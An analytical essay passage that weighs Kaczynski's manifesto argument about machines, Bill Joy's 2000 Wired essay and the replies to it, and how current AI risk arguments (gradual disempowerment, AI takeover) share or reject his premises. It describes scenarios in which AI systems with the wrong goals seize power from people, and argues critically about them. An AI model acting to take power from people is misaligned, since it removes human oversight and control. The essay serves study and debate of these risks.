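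The theory also changes what he had said about machines in 1995. In the first chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski argued that nobody can steer a complex society for long, and gave Louis XIV, Stalin and Fidel Castro as examples of powerful rulers who could not. If so, people have never had the kind of control that machines are supposed to take from them. On this account, people have been protected because powerful organisations need them. States and companies support old and disabled people partly because useful workers would resent a system that abandoned people when they could no longer work, and that reason disappears once nobody is useful.

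Kaczynski later made this prediction harsher. He now thought that the elite would be eliminated too, since its members would also cost more to keep than machines. He also thought that the machines would need less ability than he had previously assumed. They would not have to understand music, show tact or hold an ordinary conversation, but only outdo people at the technical decisions on which the dominant systems' short-term survival depended.

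### Where the comparison with natural selection is weak

Companies and states do not evolve quite as animals do. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain the difference in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to make AI systems selfish. They don't discuss Kaczynski, but much of what they write applies to him. Natural selection, in the minimal sense, needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants survive and reproduce. Many processes meet those conditions without closely resembling biological evolution. Boudry and Friederich count empires and human societies as marginal cases, because these grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction. Companies also copy ideas from their competitors, so successful traits do not pass only from parent to offspring.

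The biggest difference is that people can look ahead when they choose what survives. Dog breeding meets all three minimal conditions, yet breeders have selected for meekness and obedience, producing the opposite of a ruthless competitor. Similarly, if a regulator closes reckless banks before they ruin cautious ones, caution helps a bank survive. Boudry and Friederich do not treat this as a guarantee. Market competition can still produce results nobody wanted, and they agree that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be very dangerous.

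Kaczynski's partial answer was that customers could in principle punish companies that damage the environment, but the companies that grow fastest are the ones that learn to blunt public resistance through advertising, public relations and people's need for jobs. This happens, but not always. The same chapter of his book mentions a counterexample, the phasing-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments began to restrict them worldwide under a 1987 treaty, although companies were making money from them. Manufacturers' ability to develop substitutes helped, but the world's most powerful states and firms still accepted a limit for the sake of the long term, which should be almost impossible under Kaczynski's theory.

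Whether recklessness wins also depends on timing. Suppose the cautious savings bank loses a tenth of its remaining depositors to its rival every year. If the property market crashes after five years, the cautious bank still has 59 per cent of its original depositors and can take over the failed bank's customers. If the crash comes after twenty years, the cautious bank has only 12 per cent left and may already have closed. The theory therefore works best for disasters that are very rare compared with the speed of competition, including human extinction.

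The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, disputed the theory in *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*. He pointed out that most large organisations spend a lot on preparing for rare disasters, which they could not afford to do if Kaczynski were right. The world economy has been connected for centuries and has never shrunk by half. Hanson reckons that a total collapse would take at least thirty halvings, leaving about a billionth of the economy. He also noted that researchers could easily test the theory on small systems of competitors, and he knew of no test that supported it. The world economy's record is less reassuring about technologies that have existed for only a few decades than about wars and financial crises.

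The theory also has an internal weakness. Kaczynski had to explain why global systems would not evolve the kind of cooperation that keeps the cells in an animal's body from fighting each other. He answered that bodies evolved through many millions of trials, with large numbers of individuals in each generation, whereas there would be only dozens or perhaps hundreds of global systems, and a few failures might end the process. This is a good reason to doubt that selection would make global systems restrained, but it is also a reason to doubt that selection would reliably keep them ruthless, because luck and deliberate choices matter more when there are so few competitors. Kaczynski could reply that the systems became ruthless earlier, while they were small and numerous, but their leaders could still change course later.

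### From diagnosis to violence

After listing the futures he expected, Kaczynski concluded in paragraph 179 that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences". In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (*Bioethics*, 2018), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen examined how Kaczynski reached that conclusion. Moen's main finding was that the call to destroy industrial society rests on ethical premises that Kaczynski never stated or defended, and that are very hard to believe.

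Kaczynski counted technology's harms but almost none of its benefits, such as vaccines, sewers and a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Moen traces this to a double standard. In paragraph 69 Kaczynski admitted that primitive people were powerless against disease, but said they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people in industrial societies cannot be stoical about their problems too. Fault matters for deciding whom to blame, but its absence doesn't make an untreated infection less painful, and Kaczynski was comparing how well people lived.

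Kaczynski also conceded that the law lets people leave and live in the wild, as he had done himself, but he gave society no credit for this. In paragraph 76 he wrote that an opportunity loses its value when the system provides it, because people are still "on a leash". By that standard, nothing that industrial society does or permits can count in its favour. If there is almost nothing good about living in it and almost nothing bad about living outside it, people have nothing to lose by destroying it. Moen thinks Kaczynski's conclusion depends more on this judgement than on any of the forecasts.

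Moen also objects that Kaczynski saw only two possible futures, extermination or comfortable captivity, and gave no argument for ruling out others. This is slightly unfair, since paragraphs 175 and 176 of the manifesto describe others. But the objection does hold against Kaczynski's claim that every plausible future was at least as bad. He had no good way of knowing that, because he refused to guess how intelligent machines would behave and insisted in 2016 that no society could predict its own development over any considerable time.

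Moen thinks two of the worries are still valid once the double standard is removed. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a new technology, and people who hold back from using one may lose out to those who don't. Both are reasons to look for ways to control technology. Moen favours stronger institutions, more international cooperation and research on threats to humanity's survival, but admits it is hard to say whether these would be enough.

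A person could accept everything in paragraph 173 without supporting violence, which would also require believing that a collapse would be better than the alternatives. Kaczynski's point about dependence makes that harder to believe, because billions of people already rely on industrial farming, transport and power, and many of them would die if these suddenly stopped. He acknowledged that a collapse would cause harm, writing in paragraph 185 that "you can't eat your cake and have it too". In 2016 he added that the longer the system lasted, the worse its collapse would be. This supports acting early only if the collapse is coming anyway, which depends on the theory of self-propagating systems.

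They would also have to believe that a revolution could succeed. It would need to end industry in every country, as Moen notes, since by Kaczynski's reasoning any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage over those that gave it up. Kaczynski accepted in paragraph 195 that the revolution had to be worldwide and that it might leave dictators in charge of the system instead. He denied that he was planning society after saying nobody could, arguing that he only wanted to destroy the existing form of society and had no design for a new one. Destruction does take less planning, but it would have to happen almost everywhere at about the same time, and it would have to last. That is hard to reconcile with his view that large plans never work.

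Finally, they would have to believe that killing people would help. Nothing in the argument about machines supports this. Paragraph 193 leaves open whether the revolution would involve physical violence. Kaczynski wrote in paragraph 96 that he had to kill people to get his message before the public with some chance of making a lasting impression. He could have given the same reason for killing people to publicize any other message.

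## How did the passage reach Bill Joy's essay in Wired?

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found Kaczynski's passage about machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reprinted it in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy condemned the bombings but took Kaczynski's reasoning seriously. He then made a different argument, that people should give up research into certain technologies that could copy themselves.

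### From Kurzweil's book to Joy's friends

Kurzweil was an unlikely person to publicise Kaczynski, since he had invented a reading machine for the blind and expected people to merge with computers and become nearly immortal. He later explained that he gave the dangers of technology more room in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) because critics had complained that his first book neglected them. He printed paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and named Kaczynski only at the end. In these paragraphs, either machines take over the decisions or a small elite keeps control of the machines.

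In an imaginary conversation with a reader, Kurzweil admits that he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with. The reader asks whether people already depend on computers too much to switch them off. Kurzweil replies that they do, but that machine intelligence has not yet arrived. He rejects a return to nature because too little nature is left and there are too many people. He also thinks the benefits of technology are worth the risks, but calls this a belief that he cannot easily demonstrate.

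Joy met Kurzweil in autumn 1998 in a hotel bar at Telecosm, a technology conference at Lake Tahoe, according to Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021). Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle, who had just been on a panel with Kurzweil and now resumed their argument. Kurzweil said people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction and was alarmed to hear someone he respected call them a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book. The passage from the manifesto troubled Joy most, and readers had to turn the page to find out who had written it.

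Joy began handing friends the book to read the passage, then watching their faces as they discovered who had written it. This was a kind of blind test, since they had to judge the reasoning before they could hold its author against it. But Joy did not report how many of them agreed with it, and even unanimous agreement would show only that technologists found it plausible.

He also tried out passages by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared human beings to the marsupials of South America. Placental mammals from the north wiped out nearly all of those marsupials within a few thousand years after North and South America joined. Moravec expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, although taxes on the robots' output might support them for a long time. Joy thought this supported Kaczynski, but in Moravec's account people lose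 because robot industries outbid them, which would happen even if people had never delegated a decision to machines.

The computer scientist Danny Hillis was calmer. Over dinner in Los Angeles, he told Joy that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. Kaczynski had also expected gradual change, but he thought that was why nobody would resist in time.

### Why Joy's warning carried weight

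Markoff (2000) noted in a news report on the essay that earlier warnings of this kind had mostly come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy had developed an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, helped found Sun, worked on the Java programming language and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology, so it was hard to dismiss him as someone who disliked computers or did not understand them.

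One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but added that calling him a Luddite did not answer his argument. Joy wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

The last four words limit the concession to three of the manifesto's 232 paragraphs, and those three contain nothing in favour of violence or collapse. Markoff quoted the sentence without those words. He also reported Joy as arguing that technologists had not adequately addressed the issues Kaczynski raised, so anyone who read only the news report would have thought Joy had conceded much more than he had.

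### Self-replication and relinquishment

Joy's own argument was about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, by which he meant building things molecule by molecule. He thought these fields differed from earlier dangers, such as bombs, because their products could copy themselves. An engineered germ or a microscopic machine might multiply out of control.

The new technologies also needed less equipment. A country that wanted nuclear weapons had to obtain rare materials and closely guarded information, and even chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy expected that knowledge alone would soon enable a small group or one person to cause destruction on a scale once limited to states. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments would find it hard to intervene because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, whereas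 the older weapons had come largely from military laboratories.

Joy's main fear about genetic engineering was a "White Plague", a name he took from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by his family's murder, releases a disease that kills selectively. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. Kaczynski therefore appears in the essay both as the author of a warning and as an example of the sort of person Joy was warning about.

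In nanotechnology, the danger was "gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have destroyed all life. The engineer Eric Drexler had described this possibility in the 1980s, along with "assemblers" that might build almost any product cheaply. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers would quite likely come within twenty years, but it did not. In robotics, he expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. That might be enough to build an intelligent robot, which could then make improved copies of itself.

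Joy considered two ways of living with these dangers. One was to colonise space, but that would leave most people behind, and the survivors might take their problems with them. The other was to build shields, such as the artificial immune system for the biosphere that Drexler had proposed. Joy feared that such a system could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself.

The remaining option Joy saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that were too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. By Joy's account, the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer not creating them. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

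The example is less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty provided for no inspections, so other countries had no reliable way to catch it.

Joy saw that verification would be difficult. A nuclear test leaves measurable radioactivity, but a laboratory that makes vaccines may look much like one that makes weapons. He therefore wanted inspections of companies on an unprecedented scale, with new legal protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance because people would lose some privacy and freedom of action.

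### What Joy did with Kaczynski's argument

Joy printed the passage in full but hardly used it. He described its subject as unintended consequences and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics, which had produced resistant bacteria. The comparison does not quite fit Kaczynski's point, because nobody wanted resistant bacteria, whereas people who delegate decisions to a good machine get what they want each time and so have less reason to stop. Joy came closer when he wrote that small, sensible advances could add up to great power and great danger, but most of his examples were accidents and attacks. He did not discuss the part of the passage in which an elite controls the machines.

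He also left out nearly everything that surrounded the passage in the manifesto. Joy thought the Industrial Revolution, which Kaczynski had called a disaster, had "immeasurably improved everyone's life". Kaczynski had used diabetes to illustrate the harm medicine would do, but Joy recalled that better treatment had greatly helped his diabetic grandfather.

The biggest difference is that relinquishment works only if people can give up one part of modern technology and keep the rest, which Kaczynski had denied was possible. Joy thought, for example, that golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, was probably good if its developers took proper care. But he never listed the research he wanted to stop, so neither he nor his critics could check whether it could be separated from the rest.

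### Replies from the optimists

Kurzweil replied in October 2000 with *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought them far-fetched. He disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. Kaczynski wanted people to renounce all technology, and Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted them to abandon entire fields. Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For instance, nanotechnologists could agree not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment, or could design machines that had to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server.

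He argued against going further. Nanotechnology, he said, came from miniaturisation in a great many separate projects, so there was no single programme to halt. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people, and deprive cancer patients of treatments.

Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's paragraph on medicine to show that technology's benefits and risks are entangled. He attributed it to "one observer" and named Kaczynski only afterwards, surprising his readers as Joy had surprised his friends. But the quotation conflicts with Kurzweil's own proposals, which assume that people can forbid one kind of machine and keep the field that produced it. If all the parts of technology really depend on one another, a narrow ban should be as hopeless as a broad one.

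Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which he estimated did less than a thousandth as much damage as computers and networks did good. The comparison is weak because antivirus companies usually learn about a new virus from the first machines it infects. The owners of those machines can often restore their files, but the first victims of an engineered plague might be dead. He answered that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, which is likely, but the response could still come too late.

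The harshest reply, Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), had appeared in May. It presented the views of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. More argued that relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them both cures and military power. He added that governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If responsible people alone held back, he thought, others would gain an advantage. He wanted open societies to speed up their research so that they could build defences first.

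More also thought relinquishment was unethical, because it would prolong the suffering of people whom new treatments could save. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people had learned to accept. He thought mere survival was not enough, so he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances.

More's best practical argument is his proposal to build defences first, but it works only if defenders can keep up with attackers, and Joy had given reasons to doubt that they could. More did not mention Kaczynski. He accused Joy of not having read enough, but he mistakenly wrote that Joy's fears began with a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec, when it was Searle who was in the bar with Kurzweil.

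### Brown and Duguid on society's responses

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought both optimists and pessimists had tunnel vision. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they argued that Joy had described a runaway technology and left out the people who might slow it down. Forecasters in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties had helped bring the industry almost to a halt.

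*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) expanded the argument. In 1974, experts still expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100 by then. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers boycotted them and farmers began uprooting them. Brown and Duguid also pointed out that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A virus needs living hosts, and people have often controlled diseases by changing the conditions in which they spread, for example with sanitary codes and hand washing. They hoped Joy's warning would help prevent what he feared, as they thought earlier warnings had done.

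These examples work well against the idea that technology develops regardless of what people do, so they are also a useful answer to Kaczynski. They are less effective against Joy's main fear. A power company needs a site, a licence and customers, so its opponents have many chances to stop it, but Joy was worried about people who would need none of these. He discussed treaties, inspections and professional ethics at length, but neglected the pressure that ordinary consumers, voters and courts can exert.

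Their doubts about machines have dated badly. In 2000 they wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old child, a judgement that today's AI systems have made obsolete. In 2001 they cited a poll of robotics experts, who had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. Few experts would now be so sure that this won't happen.

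Brown and Duguid did not mention Kaczynski in their first reply. In a note to the second, they gave him as an example of the danger from individuals who cut themselves off from social networks, though they thought such people were hardly a threat to society as a whole. The example also counts against their argument that scientists are relatively safe because colleagues are always looking over their shoulders. Kaczynski escaped arrest for 17 years partly because nobody was watching him.

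### Later readers

At least one paper on AI took the passage directly from Joy. A note in *Man and Machine* (2013), on risk and trust in AI, quotes Kaczynski's sentences about increasingly complex decisions and says they appeared in Joy's "now famous article". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gave each participant one of four readings at random, including Joy's essay, to see whether experts react differently to different arguments for AI safety. The other three were an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. The survey paper called Joy's essay influential, but described it as focusing on "other technologies".

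That description is fair, and it is a reason not to treat Joy as the link between Kaczynski and today's concern about AI. Joy's essay brought the passage to new readers, but Turing, Wiener and Good had worried about losing control of machines decades earlier. A later argument can resemble Joy's without having come from it.

*Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski's collected writings, opens with Joy's sentence about showing the passage to friends, placed before the table of contents like an endorsement. The quotation omits Joy's remark about criminal insanity. Kaczynski said he had no control over the book's promotion.

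In *The Unabomber Was Right*, an essay on his website The Technium, *Wired* founding editor Kevin Kelly accepted even more of Kaczynski's analysis than Joy had, but still reached an optimistic conclusion. When Boing Boing (2009) linked to the essay, so many people commented without reading it that the site had to add a clarification. Kelly agreed that technology, which he calls "the technium", is a single system that works towards its own expansion. He found the passage about drifting into dependence hard to argue against, because computers already flew aircraft and ran electrical grids, and switching them off was not an option.

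Kelly rejected the claim that technology takes away freedom. He argued that huge numbers of young people leave mountain villages for cities every year because they expect more choices there, and that they know what they are giving up. Kaczynski could do as he liked in his cabin, but there was very little to do there, and he had filled the place with manufactured goods. Kelly also argued that a collapse would kill billions of people to bring about a life that hardly anyone wants.

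This is a strong case against destroying industrial society, but it doesn't answer the passage about machines. Kaczynski was describing how people might lose control once machines could do everything better, and that could happen even after two centuries of the gains in choice that Kelly was adding up.

Kelly repeated the argument in his book *What Technology Wants*, although some friends had advised him not to mention Kaczynski. Robin Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, *What Tech Wants*, raised another difficulty, which is that people's continuing to choose technology does not prove that they benefit overall. When everyone in an auditorium stands up to see better, each person has a good reason to stand, but they may all end up worse off. Hanson still thought that people had benefited from technology so far.

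Doug Hill noticed in The Society Pages in 2012 that Kelly's technium was very close to Ellul's idea of technique, though the two men reached opposite conclusions about freedom. Kelly's book never mentions Ellul, but it credits Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology*, which discusses Ellul on dozens of pages. Kelly may therefore have absorbed some of Ellul's theory through Winner as well as through Kaczynski.

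In *The techies' wet-dreams*, Kaczynski attacked both Kurzweil and Kelly as believers in a technological utopia. He wrote that most versions of this utopia promised immortality "at least for techies".

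## Which premises do AI risk arguments share with Kaczynski's?

Kaczynski and many people who worry about AI agree that competition pushes organisations to hand decisions to machines, and that people can lose control this way without choosing to. They also agree that dependence on the machines makes this loss hard to reverse, and that good intentions are not enough to prevent it. They disagree about what people would lose, how much of technology is to blame and what to do about it. The shared premises do not support destroying industrial society, but if one of them is false, both arguments are weaker.

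There is no official version of the argument about AI risk. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that they wanted to answer their critics but could find no single text that unified the AI safety community. They were not neutral, having founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, but people do worry about AI for different reasons. Some expect AI systems to seize power, while others expect people to give it away gradually. The second argument is much closer to Kaczynski's.

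### How gradual disempowerment works

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its civilisation even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever tried to take power. The paper starts with the reasons why companies, cultures and governments serve people, the obvious ones being votes and consumer choice. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that institutions also stay roughly in line with what people want because they need people to function. An army needs soldiers, a factory needs workers and a treasury needs taxpayers, so whoever is in charge has to keep these people fed, trained and fairly willing.

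AI could remove that need. Firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that use cheaper and more capable AI, which eventually replaces managers as well as workers. People lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

In culture, AI systems come to write most of the articles, songs and arguments, and to provide much of the companionship. Until now, a community whose beliefs left its members too sick or apathetic to work became poor, and its beliefs spread less. Once machines do the work, a community can hold such beliefs without becoming poor, so poverty no longer limits their spread.

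If a state gets its money from AI companies, and most of its officials, police and soldiers are machines, it gains little from its citizens and has little reason to fear them. Citizens may still vote, but AI systems draft and interpret the laws and advise the politicians who pass them.

Each loss makes the others harder to resist. People without wages can't pay for a political campaign, a government that doesn't need voters has less reason to tax AI on their behalf, and machine-made culture may present this to everyone as progress.

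Governments that get much of their money from oil are the nearest thing to a real example, because they depend less on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which accepts Kulveit's argument, compares a government funded by AI with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. The paper describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two are more useful examples because their governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say, which is much how Kaczynski's "soft-hearted liberals" would run the world.

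The change might also start before AI systems can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that unaided workers will first have to compete with people working with AI. If these human-AI teams are more commercially successful while their work reflects the person's values less and less, important work could drift away from what people want even while a human still approves it.

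In the worst version, people have no influence at all. Kulveit's group compared them to "cattle in an industrial farm", a phrase that Jedlička (2026) highlights in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critical study of such scenarios. Kaczynski had used a similar image, "domestic animals". The image is older than either, and Pessimists Archive's *The Unabomber was an AI doomer obviously* suggests that Kaczynski may have borrowed it from Samuel Butler, who wrote about intelligent machines in 1863.

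### Where the arguments agree

Both arguments depend mainly on a premise about competition. Dan Hendrycks gave this premise an evolutionary form in his 2023 paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". He expected companies and armies to keep whichever AI systems helped them compete, and he expected AI systems that served their own interests to spread as a result. The idea is close to Kaczynski's theory of self-propagating systems. Boudry and Friederich object that people can choose what survives, and their objection applies to both.

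Hendrycks and two co-authors returned to the subject in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They wrote that companies replace human managers with AI because "to do otherwise courts immediate economic disadvantage", although nobody means to surrender authority. Their description of the loss of control as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" closely resembles paragraph 173 of the manifesto.

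AI risk arguments about dependence are sometimes more careful than Kaczynski's. He concluded that the machines would be in control because people could not switch them off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

A society can depend completely on a technology and still control it. Britain could not have switched off its power stations in 1947 without disaster, and still could not today. Yet Parliament nationalised the electricity industry in 1947, privatised it about four decades later, and adopted policies that led to the closure of the last coal-fired station in 2024. Anyone who argues that people will permanently lose control of AI has to explain why they could not also change who owns it and how it runs.

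The explanation from Kulveit's group is that AI would take away the means people used to force such changes. In the famous 1995 passage, Kaczynski's explanation was that decisions would become too complex for people. The group's gradual disempowerment argument is closer to his 2016 book, where he wrote that organisations look after people because they need them.

In both arguments, good intentions are a weak safeguard. A well-meaning manager who refuses to automate may lose customers to a competitor who automates. Kaczynski also distrusted a well-meaning elite with no rivals, but his reason was his view of human needs, not competition.

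The argument that AI systems will seize power shares less with Kaczynski's. Dung sets it out in four premises in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. The first is that developers will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. The second is that incentives and poor coordination will lead them to build it. The third is that making such AI share its designers' goals is a hard technical problem, so somebody will build a version with the wrong goals. The fourth is that this version will try to take power from people, because power is useful for almost any goal.

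Kaczynski would have accepted the premise about incentives, and he assumed for the sake of argument that capable machines would exist. The other two premises are missing from the manifesto because he declined to guess how intelligent machines would behave.

| | Kaczynski | Gradual disempowerment | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do people go ahead? | Machines decide better, and rivals use them | AI is cheaper and better in nearly every role | Developers fear losing to rivals |
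| Does anyone have to seek power? | No | No | Yes, an AI system with the wrong goals |
| Why is it hard to reverse? | Switching off would be suicide | People lose the wages, votes and strikes that could force a change | More capable AI prevents it |
| Would obedient AI solve the problem? | No | Not by itself | Largely |
| What is at stake? | Wild freedom | Humanity's say over its institutions, and perhaps its survival | Survival and control |
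| What is the remedy? | Collapse of the whole system | Research, law and stronger institutions | Alignment research, a pause or a ban |

### The test of a safe and obedient AI

Suppose engineers built an AI that could do any job better than a person, and then proved that it was safe and obedient. It would never deceive anyone or exceed its instructions, and it would stop at once when told to.

Someone who accepted Dung's argument would have few objections left, because the hard technical problem would no longer exist. They might still worry that a dictator would give the AI its orders, and want rules about who could use it.

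People who fear gradual disempowerment would disagree among themselves. Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed early critique, thinks the convincing versions of the theory either need AI with the wrong goals or end with a few people holding all the power. He guessed that all humans losing power after engineers had solved alignment was a tenth as likely as either of those disasters. He also argued that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent.

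Defenders of the theory replied that it matters whom the AI obeys. If a government's AI obeys the state as an institution, elected politicians may end up merely approving its decisions, and if it obeys the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Because an obedient AI could lead to either outcome, the defenders would still want new laws, and perhaps new kinds of institution, before anyone used it.

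Kaczynski would object to the AI even if nobody abused it. In paragraph 174 he imagined people keeping control of their machines, and thought they might be happy but would not be free. Breaking up the elite and giving everybody an obedient AI would not help either, because people would then get whatever they wanted without effort. He thought they needed effort, so in his view their lives would get worse as the AI worked better.

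*The Unabomber's Ethics* describes how Kaczynski's book advised revolutionaries to treat the system's crises as opportunities. He therefore had reason to prefer an AI that failed, whereas people who work on AI safety are trying to prevent such crises.

The same test separates the two sides on how much technology they want to eliminate. Some members of PauseAI dislike being called opponents of AI. One of them objected in a comment on Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* that the group is "anti-AGI", meaning that it opposes artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do. The member quoted the group's statement that most members consider themselves techno-optimists. If the proof of safety were sound, they would have no more reason to protest against that AI, at least on grounds of extinction, whereas Kaczynski would still have opposed television,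 motorways and modern medicine.

The two sides still differ on what freedom means. In paragraph 94 of the manifesto, Kaczynski defined it as control, alone or in a small group, over the life-and-death matters of one's existence, such as food, shelter and defence. Kulveit and his colleagues want humanity to keep its influence over large institutions. A well-run democracy of 60 million people would give them much of what they want, but Kaczynski would consider nearly everyone in it unfree.

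Some people who study AI risk are less attached to human control than Kulveit, whose own attachment is modest. In a comment on the paper's announcement, Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that aristocrats lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, whose interests plainly counted, so the comparison works only if AI systems also have interests that count, or if people would live well without power.

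The two sides also judge technology itself differently. Moen cited the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, who share some of Kaczynski's worries but hope that technology will give people longer and better lives. Bostrom has warned that an AI arms race could wipe out humanity, and Savulescu has argued that human nature, which evolved in small tribes, is unfit for such powerful tools. Both recommend stronger institutions and more international cooperation. Savulescu would also consider changing human beings, through social or biological means, to make them more cooperative, which is close to what Kaczynski dreaded most.

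Laws and treaties have one advantage over collapse in this test, because people can repeal them. Kaczynski saw it as a merit of his revolution that nobody could reverse it. The signatories of the superintelligence statement asked for a ban only until developers could proceed safely and with public support. Some philosophers want a ban to last a long time. Sterri and Skjelbred examine how to achieve one, and doubt a proposal to rely on AI accidents as warnings that would rally support. But even they are discussing a policy for one technology.

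### Why a shared premise carries no guilt

Shortly after Kaczynski died in 2023, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, called him an "AI doomer" and complained of the doomerism that he "amplifies". If the point is that his crimes make the worry about AI false, this is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from. A patient has no reason to doubt a doctor about what arsenic does to the body just because a poisoner agrees.

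The newsletter also made two better arguments, which don't depend on who wrote the manifesto. It pointed out that employment was at a record high 28 years after Kaczynski predicted a growing surplus of workers, and that heavy regulation of AI might leave a few large companies in control of it. The employment figures are good evidence against his timing, but people can have jobs and still hand over more and more decisions to machines.

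One reader replied that a deranged man's ravings were negligible evidence for or against the dangers of AI. Another agreed that halting all progress was almost never the answer, but thought people could manage without progress in a few exceptionally dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. In an interview reported in Blaze Media's *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?*, Samuel Hammond, an economist who takes the risks of rapid innovation seriously, made a similar distinction. He thought Kaczynski was mistaken to believe that society could force itself backwards, when people still had many choices about how to design technology.

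An idea's source matters if trust in that source is the only reason to believe it. Nobody has to take Kaczynski's word for the claim that competition rewards automation, because anyone can check it against what companies do.

Kaczynski also relied on other people's reputations. In *Forward to Technological Slavery*, an introduction to his collected writings, he cited Bill Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner as people who feared where technology was leading. He wrote that Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology and would hardly fear it without good reason. But he also claimed that only the collapse of technological civilisation could avert disaster, which Joy had never accepted. Neither Joy's reputation nor Kaczynski's crimes are evidence about whether the other man's claims are true.

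There is also little sign that concern about AI came from Kaczynski. Fleming tested Kaczynski's supposed environmentalism by asking whether the ideas were similar in structure and whether one descended from the other, and the same tests work here. The argument about gradual disempowerment strongly resembles Kaczynski's in its mechanism but only weakly in its values. There is no good evidence that it descends from his, and even if it did, that would not make the argument wrong.

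On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compared Kaczynski's theory with the fear that one AI team might suddenly take over the world, and with his own students' fears that one group might come to rule the solar system. He argued that people seem to dislike the thought of future competitors and then accept almost any argument that supports the feeling. He thought the reasoning in Kaczynski's book was poor, yet all of the dozen or so reviews he had read found its conclusion obviously correct. He counted this as weak evidence against the worry.

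This is a fair reason to examine the arguments more closely, but not to dismiss them unexamined. People who like technology or profit from it may be just as quick to accept a bad argument that it is safe.

### Does the argument repeat Ellul's mistake?

If people who fear gradual disempowerment assume, as Ellul and Kaczynski did, that institutions can't steer technology, then evidence against that assumption also weakens their argument, though sharing it doesn't make them share Kaczynski's guilt.

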